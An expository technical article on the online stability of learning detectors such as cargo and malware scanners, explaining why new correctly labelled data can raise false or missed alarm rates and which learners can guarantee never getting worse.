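# Online stability of learning detectors: can new training data be kept from making a deployed detector worse?

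## What the requirement says

A detector is a system, such as a malware scanner, spam filter or surveillance system, that sorts each case into normal or alarm. Many detectors learn their rule from training examples, which are past cases labelled with the right answer. Some keep learning after deployment because smugglers and spammers change their methods. More examples usually make a detector better, but they can also make it worse. Research on online stability is about whether an operator can rule that out in advance, or at least limit the damage.

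### The surveillance setting

The strictest form of the requirement comes from security work. In *Online Learnability of Statistical Relational Learning in Anomaly Detection*, Jändel, Svenson and Wadströmer (2017), all at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, considered ports and cargo terminals. European Union projects on supply chain security motivated their work. One of these, CONTAIN, dealt with shipping containers. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists its demonstration sites as Bologna, Rotterdam/Amsterdam and Valencia.

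In the cargo version of the scenario, scanning every container costs too much, so a system computes a risk index for each one from available data, such as the senders and receivers of the goods, the owner and crew of the ship, and the details of the journey. Only containers with a high index go to the most expensive scanning. In the facility version, passengers and employees move about a port, and the system looks for people who seem to be preparing a crime, from a terrorist attack to theft by staff. In both versions, the detector uses a description of the situation built from sensors and records to classify it as normal or anomalous, and an operator receives the alerts. Threat patterns change quickly, so the detector has to keep learning.

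Customs services now run systems of roughly this kind. The WTO's *Smarter Screening*, a case study of Lithuanian customs, describes a system called DIRVA that looks for anomalies in about 1,000 X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons a day. The results of physical inspections go back into DIRVA and can support further training. Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), who are Indian Customs officials, write in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* that their cargo-scan models need periodic evaluation and retraining. They also raise the possibility of a model that adapts itself through a real-time feedback loop. In both countries an officer still decides about each vehicle or image. The Swedish scenario goes further, because nobody monitors the learning itself.

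That step depends on the difference between batch and online learning. A batch learner runs its training procedure once, on all the available data, and produces a fixed detector. An online learner receives new examples while it answers queries. If computing time is no obstacle, any batch procedure can be turned into an online learner by rerunning it on all the accumulated data whenever an example arrives. The difference matters for stability because an online learner's detector after example *m* + 1 may differ from its detector after example *m*. Jändel and colleagues assume that the system runs unattended except at scheduled maintenance checks, when an operator reviews its performance and decides whether to keep relying on it. Between two checks, a single bad update could degrade the detector without anyone noticing.

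### Two error rates and a rare threat

A detector can fail in two ways. It can raise an alarm on a normal case, and the probability of this is the false alarm rate, $P_{false}$ (called the false positive rate in machine learning). It can also raise no alarm on a harmful case, and the probability of this is the missed alarm rate, $P_{missed}$ (the false negative rate). Many detectors compute a score for each case and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the missed alarm rate but increases the false alarm rate. A detector that always raises an alarm has a missed alarm rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%, and one that never raises an alarm has the reverse.

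Small changes in the false alarm rate matter because harmful cases are rare. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) describes ratios of 1 malicious example to 10,000 as common in its field. Suppose the same ratio holds at a port that handles a million containers a year, so that 100 are harmful. A detector with a missed alarm rate of 10% catches 90 of them. If its false alarm rate is 0.4%, inspectors also open about 4,000 innocent containers, or 44 for every harmful one they find. If new training data then raises the false alarm rate to 0.9%, they open about 9,000 innocent containers, 5,000 more than before, and find the same 90 harmful ones.

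The share of alarms that are genuine is the detector's precision. With π for the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-P_{missed})}{\pi\,(1-P_{missed}) + (1-\pi)\,P_{false}}.$$

At the port, precision falls from 2.2% to 1.0%. When π is tiny, the second term is much larger than the first, so precision is nearly proportional to 1/$P_{false}$. Doubling the false alarm rate therefore roughly halves precision.

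People tend to miss this unless they do the arithmetic, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the example of a small computer network with a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are genuine. Axelsson expected a security officer who gets mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm, including the genuine ones. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) puts the false alarm rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with the rare exception at 1 in 1,000.

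Newer detectors can also produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested systems that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One of their detectors ranked a random attack above a random negative session 88% of the time, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the effect of the base rate alone in a table of hypothetical cases. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a missed alarm rate of 10%, precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3% when attacks go from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4%.

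False alarms also take up the attention of trained staff, which is scarce. Benedict (2026), in *Border Security*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, reported that American border officers scanned 27% of commercial vehicles in fiscal 2024. Officials at all four field offices that auditors asked said they did not always have enough people to make full use of the new scanners. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) adds that false alarms reduce trust and cause alarm fatigue, and tired operators overlook the alarms that matter. For such reasons, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises researchers to discuss false positives in relation to the base rate of harmless cases, which shows readers the workload.

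The missed alarm rate still matters at least as much as the false alarm rate. At the port, a rise of half a percentage point in the missed alarm rate lets through, on average, one more harmful container every two years, and that container may hold a bomb. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* suggests that a miss can cost millions of times as much as a false alarm. Because the two rates count different errors with very different consequences, a sensible requirement has to constrain both.

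### Practical stability

Jändel and colleagues start from what an operator needs. The detector is useful only while its false alarm rate stays below some limit $T_{false}$ and its missed alarm rate below some limit $T_{missed}$. The limits depend on the site and the job. Write $S_m$ for a training set of *m* examples, and $P_{false}(S_m)$ for the false alarm rate of the detector that has learned from it. If the detector has processed *m* examples at the time of a check, practical stability requires that

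$$P_{false}(S_{m+m'}) < T_{false} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{missed}(S_{m+m'}) < T_{missed} \quad\text{for every } m' \text{ with } 0 < m' \le m^*.$$

Here *m*\* is the largest number of examples that can arrive before the next check, which is the maximum arrival rate multiplied by the maintenance period. If inspectors label at most 50 containers a day and the operator checks the detector every 30 days, *m*\* is 1,500. Both error rates must then stay under their limits after each of the next 1,500 examples.

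Because of the word "each", the requirement applies between checks as well as at them. A detector might pass today's check at 0.4%, jump to 3% after 500 examples, and return to 0.4% by the next check. It would fail the requirement, but neither check would show it. The requirement is also a claim about the future. On the day of the check, the operator can measure the current detector, but the formula covers 1,500 later versions, each trained on examples that nobody has seen yet.

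### Universal stability

A stronger property would remove that difficulty. A detector is universally stable if, for every *m*,

$$P_{false}(S_{m+1}) \le P_{false}(S_m) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{missed}(S_{m+1}) \le P_{missed}(S_m).$$

No added training example ever raises either error rate.

For a detector that is within its limits now, universal stability implies practical stability. Suppose a check finds $P_{false}(S_m) < T_{false}$. Under universal stability, no new example raises the rate, so every later rate is also below the limit. The same reasoning applies to missed alarms. The argument does not use *m*\*, so it holds for a maintenance interval of any length, and one successful check is enough permanently, provided that the cases themselves do not drift. In the paper's words, such systems "can be trusted to learn online indefinitely".

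Practical stability does not imply universal stability. If the limit is 1% and the next example raises the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.9%, practical stability holds but universal stability is broken. These are the same figures as at the port, so the rise adds 5,000 needless inspections a year. Practical stability permits this because whoever set the limit at 1% has already accepted false alarm rates up to that level.

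A weakness of universal stability is that a detector can satisfy it by learning nothing. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) and *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) both note that a learner which always returns the same fixed model never gets worse. A useless detector with a false alarm rate of 30% could keep that rate forever and still be universally stable. Theorists therefore usually want learners to be consistent as well, meaning that their error approaches the best achievable as data grow without limit.

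It also forbids trade-offs that an operator might welcome. Suppose an inspector finds drugs in a refrigerated container of bananas. Learning from that example cuts the missed alarm rate from 10% to 5%, but it makes legitimate banana shipments look a little more suspicious and raises the false alarm rate from 0.40% to 0.41%. Over a year, the port catches five more harmful containers but makes about 100 more needless inspections. That is 20 needless inspections for each additional harmful container caught, compared with the detector's current average of 44 per catch. Most operators would readily accept this trade-off. Universal stability forbids it because one of the two rates went up, while practical stability allows it as long as both stay under their limits.

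The strict requirement is therefore partly a convenience. It is stricter than anyone at the port needs, but it gives a guarantee that does not depend on the limits or the maintenance schedule. Jändel and colleagues did not think it could be met. They studied statistical relational learning, a family of methods that learns rules about objects and the relations between them, and called universal stability for these methods "a chimera at the present state of the art". A toy model and an experiment made them doubt even a looser rule of thumb.

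### Readings of "never worse"

Other researchers have asked for learners that never get worse with more data, and usually call them monotone learners. Their results are relevant only where their definition matches the requirement here, and often it does not. Definitions differ in how they treat randomness in the training sample and in which quantity must not rise.

The error rates are probabilities over the cases that the detector will meet, while the training set is whatever examples happened to arrive. Jändel and colleagues want the inequalities to hold "under any circumstances", which most naturally means in every run, whichever examples have come so far and whichever comes next.

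Much of the mathematical literature settles for an average over possible training sets. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, gave the standard definition. Let $R(A(S_n))$ be the risk of learner *A* after *n* examples, meaning its expected loss on a new case. The learner is monotone at size *n*, for a given source of data, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S_{n+1})) - R(A(S_n))\big] \le 0,$$

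where the expectation runs over all training sets that the source might have produced. They call the property global if it holds at every size and for every source over the domain in question, and weak if it holds only from some size onward. Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, and Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, also work with averages.

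The expected false alarm rate can fall even when the rate at a particular port rises. Suppose the rate is 0.4%, that nine out of ten possible next examples would lower it to 0.3%, and that the tenth would raise it to 1.2%. The expected rate after one more example is 0.39%, a slight improvement. But a port that draws the tenth example ends up with three times as many false alarms and a detector over its 1% limit. Viering and colleagues point out that in practice an organisation may get only one chance to gather data and submit a model, so it cares about that single run.

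A guarantee with high probability falls between a guarantee on average and a guarantee with certainty. Mhammedi calls a learner risk-monotonic if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its risk does not rise at any step from some sample size onward. Here δ limits the chance of failure over the entire sequence. If the limit applies to each update separately, the chance of at least one failure grows quickly with the number of updates. Viering and colleagues compare each new model with the old one using a statistical test that wrongly approves a worse model with probability at most α, and they prove that a run of *n* rounds is monotone with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. At α = 5% and 40 rounds, that probability is about 13%. To be 95% sure of all 40 rounds, the operator would need an α of about 0.13%.

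Both weaker readings also assume that training examples are drawn at random. A guarantee about typical draws therefore offers little assurance about an example that an attacker chose to do harm. The every-run reading covers malicious examples as well as ordinary ones.

The quantity that must not rise is usually overall error, the share of all cases that the detector judges wrongly. This is a poor guide when threats are rare. The port's detector makes about 4,010 mistakes a year, of which 4,000 are false alarms and 10 are misses. An update that cuts the false alarm rate to 0.3% and raises the missed alarm rate to 90% would reduce the total to about 3,090. Overall error would fall by almost a quarter, but the detector would catch 10 harmful containers a year instead of 90. A detector that never raised an alarm would make only 100 mistakes in a million cases. Jändel and colleagues note that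 their problem has several objectives and so does not fit the standard theory, which assumes a single loss function. The theorems apply only after someone combines the two rates into one number, and a badly chosen number hides this kind of failure.

Constraining each error rate separately, as both of their requirements do, closes that gap but does not protect individual cases. An update might clear 400 innocent containers that the old version stopped and stop 300 innocent ones that it let through. The false alarm rate falls, but 300 shippers now have a problem they did not have before. Each of those 300 cases is a negative flip, a case that the old version judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly. The most demanding reading of "never worse" permits no negative flips. If an update meets that standard, the new version's mistakes are a subset of the old version's, so neither error rate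 can rise. If neither rate rises, overall error cannot rise at a fixed base rate. The reverse does not hold in either case, since overall error can fall while one of the rates rises, and both rates can fall while some cases flip negatively.

Universal stability is at the demanding end of the first scale, because it must hold on every run, and in the middle of the second, because it must hold for each error rate. The typical theorem concerns the average run and a single loss. To apply such a theorem to a port, a reader would need to extend it from the average run to every run and from a single loss to each error rate.

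### The older meaning of stability

The word "stability" already had a different technical meaning in learning theory. *Stability Conditions for Online Learnability* (Ross and Bagnell, 2011) explains that it measures how sensitive a learner's output is to a small change in its training data, such as deleting or replacing one example. The paper takes a strong version, called uniform stability, from Bousquet and Elisseeff. Under uniform stability, removing any one of *m* examples changes the loss on every possible case by at most ε(*m*), which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. The paper's own "online stability" is a related condition, adapted to data that arrive in sequence.

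Such a bound limits the size of a change but ignores its direction. Suppose a detector's false alarm rate can move by at most 1/*m* when it learns its *m*-th example. At *m* = 1,000 the limit is a tenth of a percentage point, and it keeps shrinking as *m* grows. But the permitted moves between the 1,000th and the 2,000th example add up to about 69 percentage points, and the definition allows all of them to be increases. Conversely, universal stability allows a detector's false alarm rate to drop abruptly, say from 0.8% to 0.2% after a single example.

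Ross and Bagnell's term "universally stable" can be confusing here. "Universally" means that the small-change property holds whatever distribution the data come from. A learner can have that property and still get worse with the next example.

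## How one more correct example can make a detector worse

Mislabelled examples and changing threats can make a detector worse, but one more example can also raise the error when every label is correct and the source of the cases never changes. Sometimes the error rises even when averaged over all the training sets that the source could produce, so an unlucky sample cannot be the whole explanation.

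One more correct example can make a detector worse because detectors generalise. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a learner that masters each situation separately. As long as it forgets nothing and the source stays the same, this learner never gets worse, because an example of one situation doesn't affect any other. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation. A port could not use such a learner, since no two containers are exactly alike. Each example has to change the judgement of a port's detector about other containers too, and some of those changes can be mistakes.

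### A fit with one parameter

Loog and colleagues constructed an example small enough to work through by hand. A source produces two kinds of point, each with an input *x* and a correct output *y*. One point in ten is (1, 1), and the rest are (1/10, 1). The learner fits a line through the origin, *y* = *hx*, by choosing the number *h* that minimises the total absolute error |*hx* − *y*| over its training points. The first kind of point is fitted exactly only when *h* = 1 and the second only when *h* = 10, so no line fits both.

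If *k* of the *n* training points are of the first kind, the total training loss is

$$k\,|h-1| + (n-k)\left|\tfrac{h}{10}-1\right| = k\,|h-1| + \tfrac{n-k}{10}\,|h-10|.$$

Moving *h* from 1 to 10 adds 9*k* to the first term and subtracts 9(*n* − *k*)/10 from the second. The best fit is therefore *h* = 1 when *k* is greater than *n*/11 and *h* = 10 when *k* is smaller. When *k* = *n*/11, the two fit equally well, and the learner uses the smaller value, *h* = 1.

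On new points, *h* = 1 has a lower risk, or expected loss, than *h* = 10. With *h* = 1, the error is zero on the first kind and 0.9 on the second, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With *h* = 10, the error is 9 on the first kind and zero on the second, so the risk is 0.1 × 9 = 0.90.

Suppose the learner has seen eleven points, exactly one of them of the first kind. One is enough for it to fit *h* = 1. The twelfth point is of the second kind, as nine points in ten are, and its output is correct. But the learner now needs at least 12/11 points of the first kind and has only one, so the fit jumps to *h* = 10 and the risk rises from 0.81 to 0.90. This happens in about 35% of runs. In the other runs the twelfth point does not change the fit, because a learner with no points of the first kind among its first eleven would now need two. The average risk is 0.841 after ten examples, 0.838 after eleven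 and 0.869 after twelve.

The same thing happens after 22 examples, 33, and every further multiple of 11, because each time the learner needs one more point of the first kind. The rises get smaller (0.031 at the twelfth example, 0.023 at the twenty-third), and the average risk tends to 0.81. But the oscillation never ends, so the learner does not become monotone however large the training set gets.

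The average loss can rise here because the line cannot fit both kinds of point, and one more example can shift the fit from one kind towards the other. Several common explanations for bad learning curves do not apply. The loss is convex, so the learner cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and it finds the exact best fit to its data. It has only one parameter to estimate, and the test uses the same loss that it minimises. Loog and colleagues proved that linear models also have this weakness under squared loss and hinge loss (the basis of support vector machines, a standard type of classifier). For any training-set size, there is a source for which the next example raises the average loss.

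A squared-loss version of the example is closer to the situation at a port, because the point (1, 1) now turns up only once in 100,000 draws. As long as the training set contains only common points, *h* = 10 and the predictions are almost always right. A single rare point in a small training set moves *h* towards 1 and makes the prediction worse for every common point. In a larger training set, a rare point has less influence on *h*, but the set is also more likely to contain one. Up to about 100 examples, the greater chance of including a rare point outweighs its smaller influence, and the average loss rises by roughly a quarter before it starts to fall.

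All this is consistent with standard learning theory. As Loog and colleagues point out, its theorems only give an upper bound on a learner's excess loss. The bound falls steadily as data grow, but the actual excess loss can rise and fall beneath it.

It matters a good deal whether the learner's model can represent the truth. Loog and colleagues showed that estimates of a bell curve's variance can get worse with more data when the data do not follow a bell curve. Sellke and Yin proved that when the data do follow one, the average loss falls with each added example once there are enough for it to be finite. Nobody can count on container risk scores or smugglers' behaviour following the model that a detector assumes.

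Regularisation, the usual remedy for unstable fits, adds a penalty for large parameter values, but it does not reliably help here. In one of the squared-loss examples, the average risk falls steadily without a penalty, and adding a small one makes the risk rise at some training-set sizes. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review by Viering and Loog (2021), reports that choosing the best penalty at each training-set size guarantees a monotone curve in certain settings.

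### Peaking

A correct example can also make a detector worse by bringing the number of examples close to the number of quantities the learner has to estimate. For example, a linear detector might use *d* measurements of each container. With fewer than *d* examples, many sets of weights reproduce all the training labels exactly, and the standard method chooses the set with the smallest weights. As the number of examples approaches *d*, there is little choice left, and reproducing every accidental detail of the sample can require weights so large that a slight difference in a new container changes the verdict. With many more than *d* examples, an exact fit is usually impossible, and the accidental details average out.

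The error therefore falls at first, climbs to a peak near *n* = *d*, and falls again. Statisticians call this peaking, and deep-learning researchers call it sample-wise double descent. Viering and Loog trace the first observation to 1989. They also describe an analysis in which Raudys and Duin attribute the peak to the estimates of the data's spread. The detector divides by these estimates, and some are close to zero, so a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in the weights. A detector with 200 measurements per container could get worse as its training set approaches 200 examples, even if it can represent the perfect rule.

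Tuned regularisation can prevent peaking. Viering and Loog cite a proof that the peak disappears at the best penalty if the measurements are uncorrelated and equally spread out, but they warn that performance is very sensitive to the choice of penalty. The best penalty also depends on the number of examples, so an operator whose detector learns every day would have to keep retuning it, using data that are scarce when the peak is near. Support vector machines, by contrast, showed no peak in Duin's experiments.

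### Dipping

The error recovers after a peak, but with dipping it may fall for a while and then rise and stay high however much data arrives. Dipping usually happens because the learner minimises a smoother loss in place of the error rate that the operator cares about. Most learners do this because each verdict is either right or wrong, so the error rate changes in jumps and is hard to minimise directly.

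In the one-parameter example, suppose that both kinds of point are harmful cases and that the detector raises an alarm whenever *hx*, its output, is at least 0.5, where an output of 1 stands for "alarm". With *h* = 10 it catches every case. With *h* = 1 it gives the second kind a score of only 0.1, so it misses 90% of all cases. After one training example the average missed alarm rate is 9%, because only one run in ten starts with *h* = 1. The rate rises to 59% after ten examples and tends to 90% as the training set grows, even though the average absolute loss approaches its minimum of 0.81 over the same period.

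According to Viering and Loog, dipping requires both this kind of mismatch and a model that cannot represent the truth. A consistent learner cannot dip, since its error approaches the best achievable. When both conditions hold, the damage can be extreme. They cite a constructed source on which every linear classifier trained with a convex substitute loss misclassifies nearly every case. They also report dipping in a nearest-neighbour method for outlier detection, the type of task in the Swedish port scenario. With more data, the method got worse at ranking anomalies above normal cases.

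Universal stability constrains two error rates, but a learner normally minimises one loss, so a mismatch is hard to avoid. Even the overall error would only be a substitute for the two separate rates.

It helps to combine a model flexible enough to represent the truth with a substitute loss that has its minimum where the error rate does. Regularisation does not help, because it leaves the mismatch in place. In the example above, a penalty on large values of *h* would make the problem worse by pushing the fit away from *h* = 10.

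### When two examples are worse than one

Flexible rules can also get worse with more examples. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, can represent almost any pattern. Yet Pestov cites a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi for a data source on which this rule makes fewer errors with one training example than with two.

Such a source is easy to construct. Let 10% of cases be harmful, all at position 0 on a line, and let the other 90% be normal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. With one training example, the rule gives every case the same label. With two examples of different kinds, the boundary lies halfway between them, and on average the harmful example claims 62.5% of the line, although the harmful cases occupy a single point. The average error rates are:

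| Training examples | False alarm rate | Missed alarm rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 81.0% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 72.9% | 18.0% |

With still more data, all three figures tend to zero, so the rule is consistent on this source, but it is not monotone. Individual runs can change far more than the averages. If the first example is normal, a detector trained on it alone never raises an alarm. If the second is harmful, the false alarm rate rises from zero to between 50% and 75%, even though both labels are correct.

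The nearest-neighbour rule has no penalty to tune. The closest equivalent is the number of neighbours that vote on each case, and with one or two examples there are hardly any numbers to choose from. Pestov says that similar counterexamples are easy to find for other common consistent rules, including those that get worse when they split one region of cases into two too early.

A good detector may also get worse because it may already be right. Viering and Loog give the example of a learner that estimates how often a fair coin lands heads and starts with an estimate of one half. After one toss, the estimate moves to 1/3 or 2/3. Whichever way the coin lands, the expected loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the next outcome) rises from 0.69 to 0.75. More tosses eventually bring it back down. A carefully tuned detector is in a similar position, since the closer its rule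 is to the best one, the less a new example can improve it. Regularisation can cause the same temporary rise in loss if the penalty happens to hold the learner at the right answer, because the first examples then move it away.

### How often it happens

All these examples are artificial. To find out how common the problem is on real data, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves. They trained 28 standard learners on 265 public datasets, starting with 16 examples and enlarging the training set by about 9% at each step. They repeated each curve 25 times with different splits of the data and averaged the results.

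Small rises in such a curve may be noise, so they used a strict test. For each curve, they found the two training-set sizes between which the average error rose most. They then ran a paired t-test on the 25 repeats, corrected for the number of pairs of sizes they could have picked. They counted the curve as non-monotone only if the rise was significant.

On data without any rescaling of the measurements, 14.4% of the curves were ill-behaved, nearly double the earlier estimate. That figure also includes non-convex curves, where progress speeds up somewhere instead of slowing down. These curves can still improve at every step, so the share of non-monotone curves, 10.4%, is more relevant. The test can produce up to 5% false positives in the worst case, which is too few to explain the overall result, but the lowest figures for single learners are hard to tell from noise.

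The learners differed enormously. These are the shares of curves with each problem for eight of them:

| Learner | Ill-behaved | Non-monotone | Peaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 24.9% | 22.6% | 4.2% |
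| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 32.5% | 24.5% |

Linear discriminant analysis does worst here, largely because of peaking. Its peaks occur, as theory predicts, when there are about as many training examples as measurements per example. Trees and combinations of trees do best, but even the combinations dipped severely on one dataset of endgames from the board game dou shou qi.

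The multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, learns from its data in batches, and the last batch contains whatever is left over. If a batch holds 200 examples, the 401st example ends up in a batch of its own, and training on a batch that small can make the network worse. Yan and colleagues attribute most of the perceptron's peaks to these small final batches. Standardising the measurements, so that they all have a similar range, removed those peaks and reduced the share of non-monotone curves from 21.1% to 9.4%. Standardising made little difference to most other learners and none to linear discriminant analysis.

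All the learners ran on default settings. Yan and colleagues left tuning for later work because of the computing time it would need, since the database had already taken 600,000 processor hours. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the bad behaviour tuned regularisation would remove. The ridge classifier, which has a built-in penalty, still peaked on about one dataset in ten at its default setting.

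For an operator, 10.4% probably understates the problem, because the curves show overall error averaged over 25 runs, at training-set sizes 9% apart. A learner can pass this test and still raise its false alarm rate, get worse in a single run, or get worse for a few examples between two measured sizes, all of which universal stability rules out.

### Large neural networks

The database consists of tables with one row per case and one column per measurement. A system that scores containers by sender, owner and route works on this kind of data. A system that examines X-ray images usually relies on a much larger neural network, and results on tables are weak evidence about such networks. Neural networks vary a great deal even on tables. Among the recent learners added in the final version of the database, Yan and colleagues found ill-behaved curves on 74.3% of datasets for the network TabNet,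 5.3% for RealMLP and 1.5% for TabPFN v2. The last two figures may be too low, because the developers of both systems had used some of the same datasets in designing them.

Recent experiments on other kinds of data have had mixed results. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 60,000 images. Larger training sets gave lower error, but each size was six to ten times the previous one, so a peak in error between two sizes would not show up.

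*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports a peak when experimenters varied the number of training examples given to a physical network, an analogue device with a fixed number of parameters. The peak was not where they expected it, which they attributed to the device's small size and to the fact that its parameters cannot be negative. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recounts earlier work that found double descent in deep networks as the training set grew. The effect was strong when some training labels were wrong, and the peak was higher when more of them were wrong. A port whose inspectors sometimes mislabel containers would therefore have more reason to expect a peak than one with perfect records.

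*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, a common type of image model. It suggests that ordinary training practice, such as stopping before the network fits its data perfectly, may prevent it. That would be encouraging for regularisation, since early stopping has much the same effect as a penalty. But the observation is about adding parameters, whereas a deployed detector keeps its size and receives more data. Yan and colleagues point out that scaling studies that do vary the amount of data use only a few, widely spaced dataset sizes.

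An operator also can't assume that a large network is far from any peak. Viering and Loog describe theoretical results in which some nonlinear models can peak twice, once when the number of examples matches the number of input measurements and again when it matches the number of parameters. If a port labels 50 containers a day, a detector with 500 measurements and 10 million parameters would reach the first point in ten days and the second after more than 500 years.

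## Which learners can keep the promise

If some training labels are wrong, or if harmful and innocent cases sometimes look identical, only a detector that never changes its verdicts can satisfy universal stability in every run and for every source of data.

Suppose a new example makes a detector start raising alarms on some type of container. The change is an improvement at a port where most containers of that type are harmful. But when labels are noisy, the same training set could have come from a port where nine in ten containers of that type are innocent, and there the change makes the detector worse. If nearly all the traffic is of that type, improvements on other types can't compensate. The learner can't distinguish the two ports, because the examples are the same at both. This argument applies to any learner and any change of verdict.

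The bad runs may be very rare. Suppose a learner decides by majority vote, and 10% of containers of a certain type are harmful. In 2.8% of runs, at least two of the first three examples of that type are harmful, and the learner then raises an alarm on every such container. After 101 examples, the chance of a harmful majority is below one in a trillion. An operator could ignore a risk that small, but the strict requirement of Jändel and colleagues does not permit it.

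### Why two error rates are harder than one

That argument depends on what the learner doesn't know. Having two error rates causes trouble even for a learner that knows the source perfectly. Suppose 2,000 innocent and 15 harmful containers a year get a risk score between 0.6 and 0.7. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 catches the 15 but adds 2,000 needless inspections. Raising it again saves the inspections and misses the 15. In general, if an update adds alarms on a group of cases *A* and drops none,

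$$P_{false}\ \text{rises by}\ P(A \mid \text{normal}), \qquad P_{missed}\ \text{falls by}\ P(A \mid \text{harmful}).$$

Wherever normal and harmful cases overlap, *A* contains some of each. Changing only the threshold, in either direction, then breaks universal stability, even if the change fixes far more errors than it introduces.

An update that adds some alarms and drops others can still pass. If it drops alarms on a group *D*, it needs

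$$P(A \mid \text{normal}) \le P(D \mid \text{normal}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(A \mid \text{harmful}) \ge P(D \mid \text{harmful}).$$

For example, a detector might stop raising alarms on a group of 3,000 innocent and 5 harmful containers and start raising them on a group of 2,000 innocent and 15 harmful ones. Such swaps are possible only while the detector ranks cases badly. Once its alarms cover the cases with the highest ratio of harmful to innocent, every update that lowers one rate raises the other, so universal stability prevents any further change.

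A detector's starting point also limits what it can learn under universal stability. A new detector that raises no alarms has a false alarm rate of zero. That rate can never rise, so the detector can never learn to raise an alarm on any kind of case that is sometimes innocent.

### Detectors that can only improve

Now suppose that every label is correct and that no harmful case looks the same as an innocent one. The training data then determine the correct verdict on some cases and leave it open on the rest. An update that changes only verdicts the data determine is safe, because each change corrects a mistake. If an update changes an open verdict, the change is wrong for some source that fits the data. A learner can therefore meet the strict requirement by changing only the verdicts that the data determine. The number of such verdicts depends on what the learner's designers know about the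 harmful class.

Without prior knowledge of what separates malicious from benign cases, training data determine the right answer only for cases already seen. A malware scanner can work within that limit by storing a fingerprint of each known malicious file and raising an alarm only when a file's fingerprint matches one on the list. Each new malicious example adds an entry, and benign examples change nothing, so the false alarm rate stays at zero and the missed alarm rate never rises. But the scanner doesn't generalise, so an attacker can evade it by changing one byte of a known malicious file, which gives the file a new fingerprint.

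Mhammedi describes a similar learner, called "memorize", which gives each case seen in training its majority label and every other case a default label. It needs correct labels to keep the promise. Suppose the default is "normal" and 10% of the cases of some type are harmful. With no examples of that type, the learner is wrong about 10% of them. After one example, it gives every case of that type the example's label, and its average error on the type rises to 18%.

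The training data determine the verdict on more cases if the designers know the shape of the harmful class. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) analyses the closure algorithm, which flags a case only if every classifier that has the right shape and fits the training data would flag it. If the harmful class is a box, defined by a range of values for each feature, the algorithm draws the smallest box that contains all the harmful training examples.

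In a hypothetical example, a scanner measures the entropy of a file's bytes (high in compressed or encrypted files) and the number of system functions the file imports. Malicious files are spread evenly over entropies from 6 to 8 and import counts from 0 to 40, and benign files over entropies from 3 to 6 and import counts from 0 to 200. The scanner starts with two malicious examples, at (6.5, 10) and (7.5, 30).

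| Latest example | Entropy range | Import range | Missed alarm rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first two files | 6.5–7.5 | 10–30 | 75.0% | 0% |
| Malicious, (7.0, 36) | 6.5–7.5 | 10–36 | 67.5% | 0% |
| Malicious, (7.9, 20) | 6.5–7.9 | 10–36 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Benign but labelled malicious, (5.0, 120) | 5.0–7.9 | 10–120 | 28.8% | 18.3% |

While the labels are correct, the learned box always lies inside the true one, so there are no false alarms and the misses only shrink. With *n* malicious examples, the average missed alarm rate is

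$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2,$$

which is 33% for 10 examples, 3.9% for 100 and 0.4% for 1,000. Then one mislabelled file stretches the box over nearly a fifth of all benign files. No later example can undo the damage, because the smallest box around the malicious examples never gets smaller.

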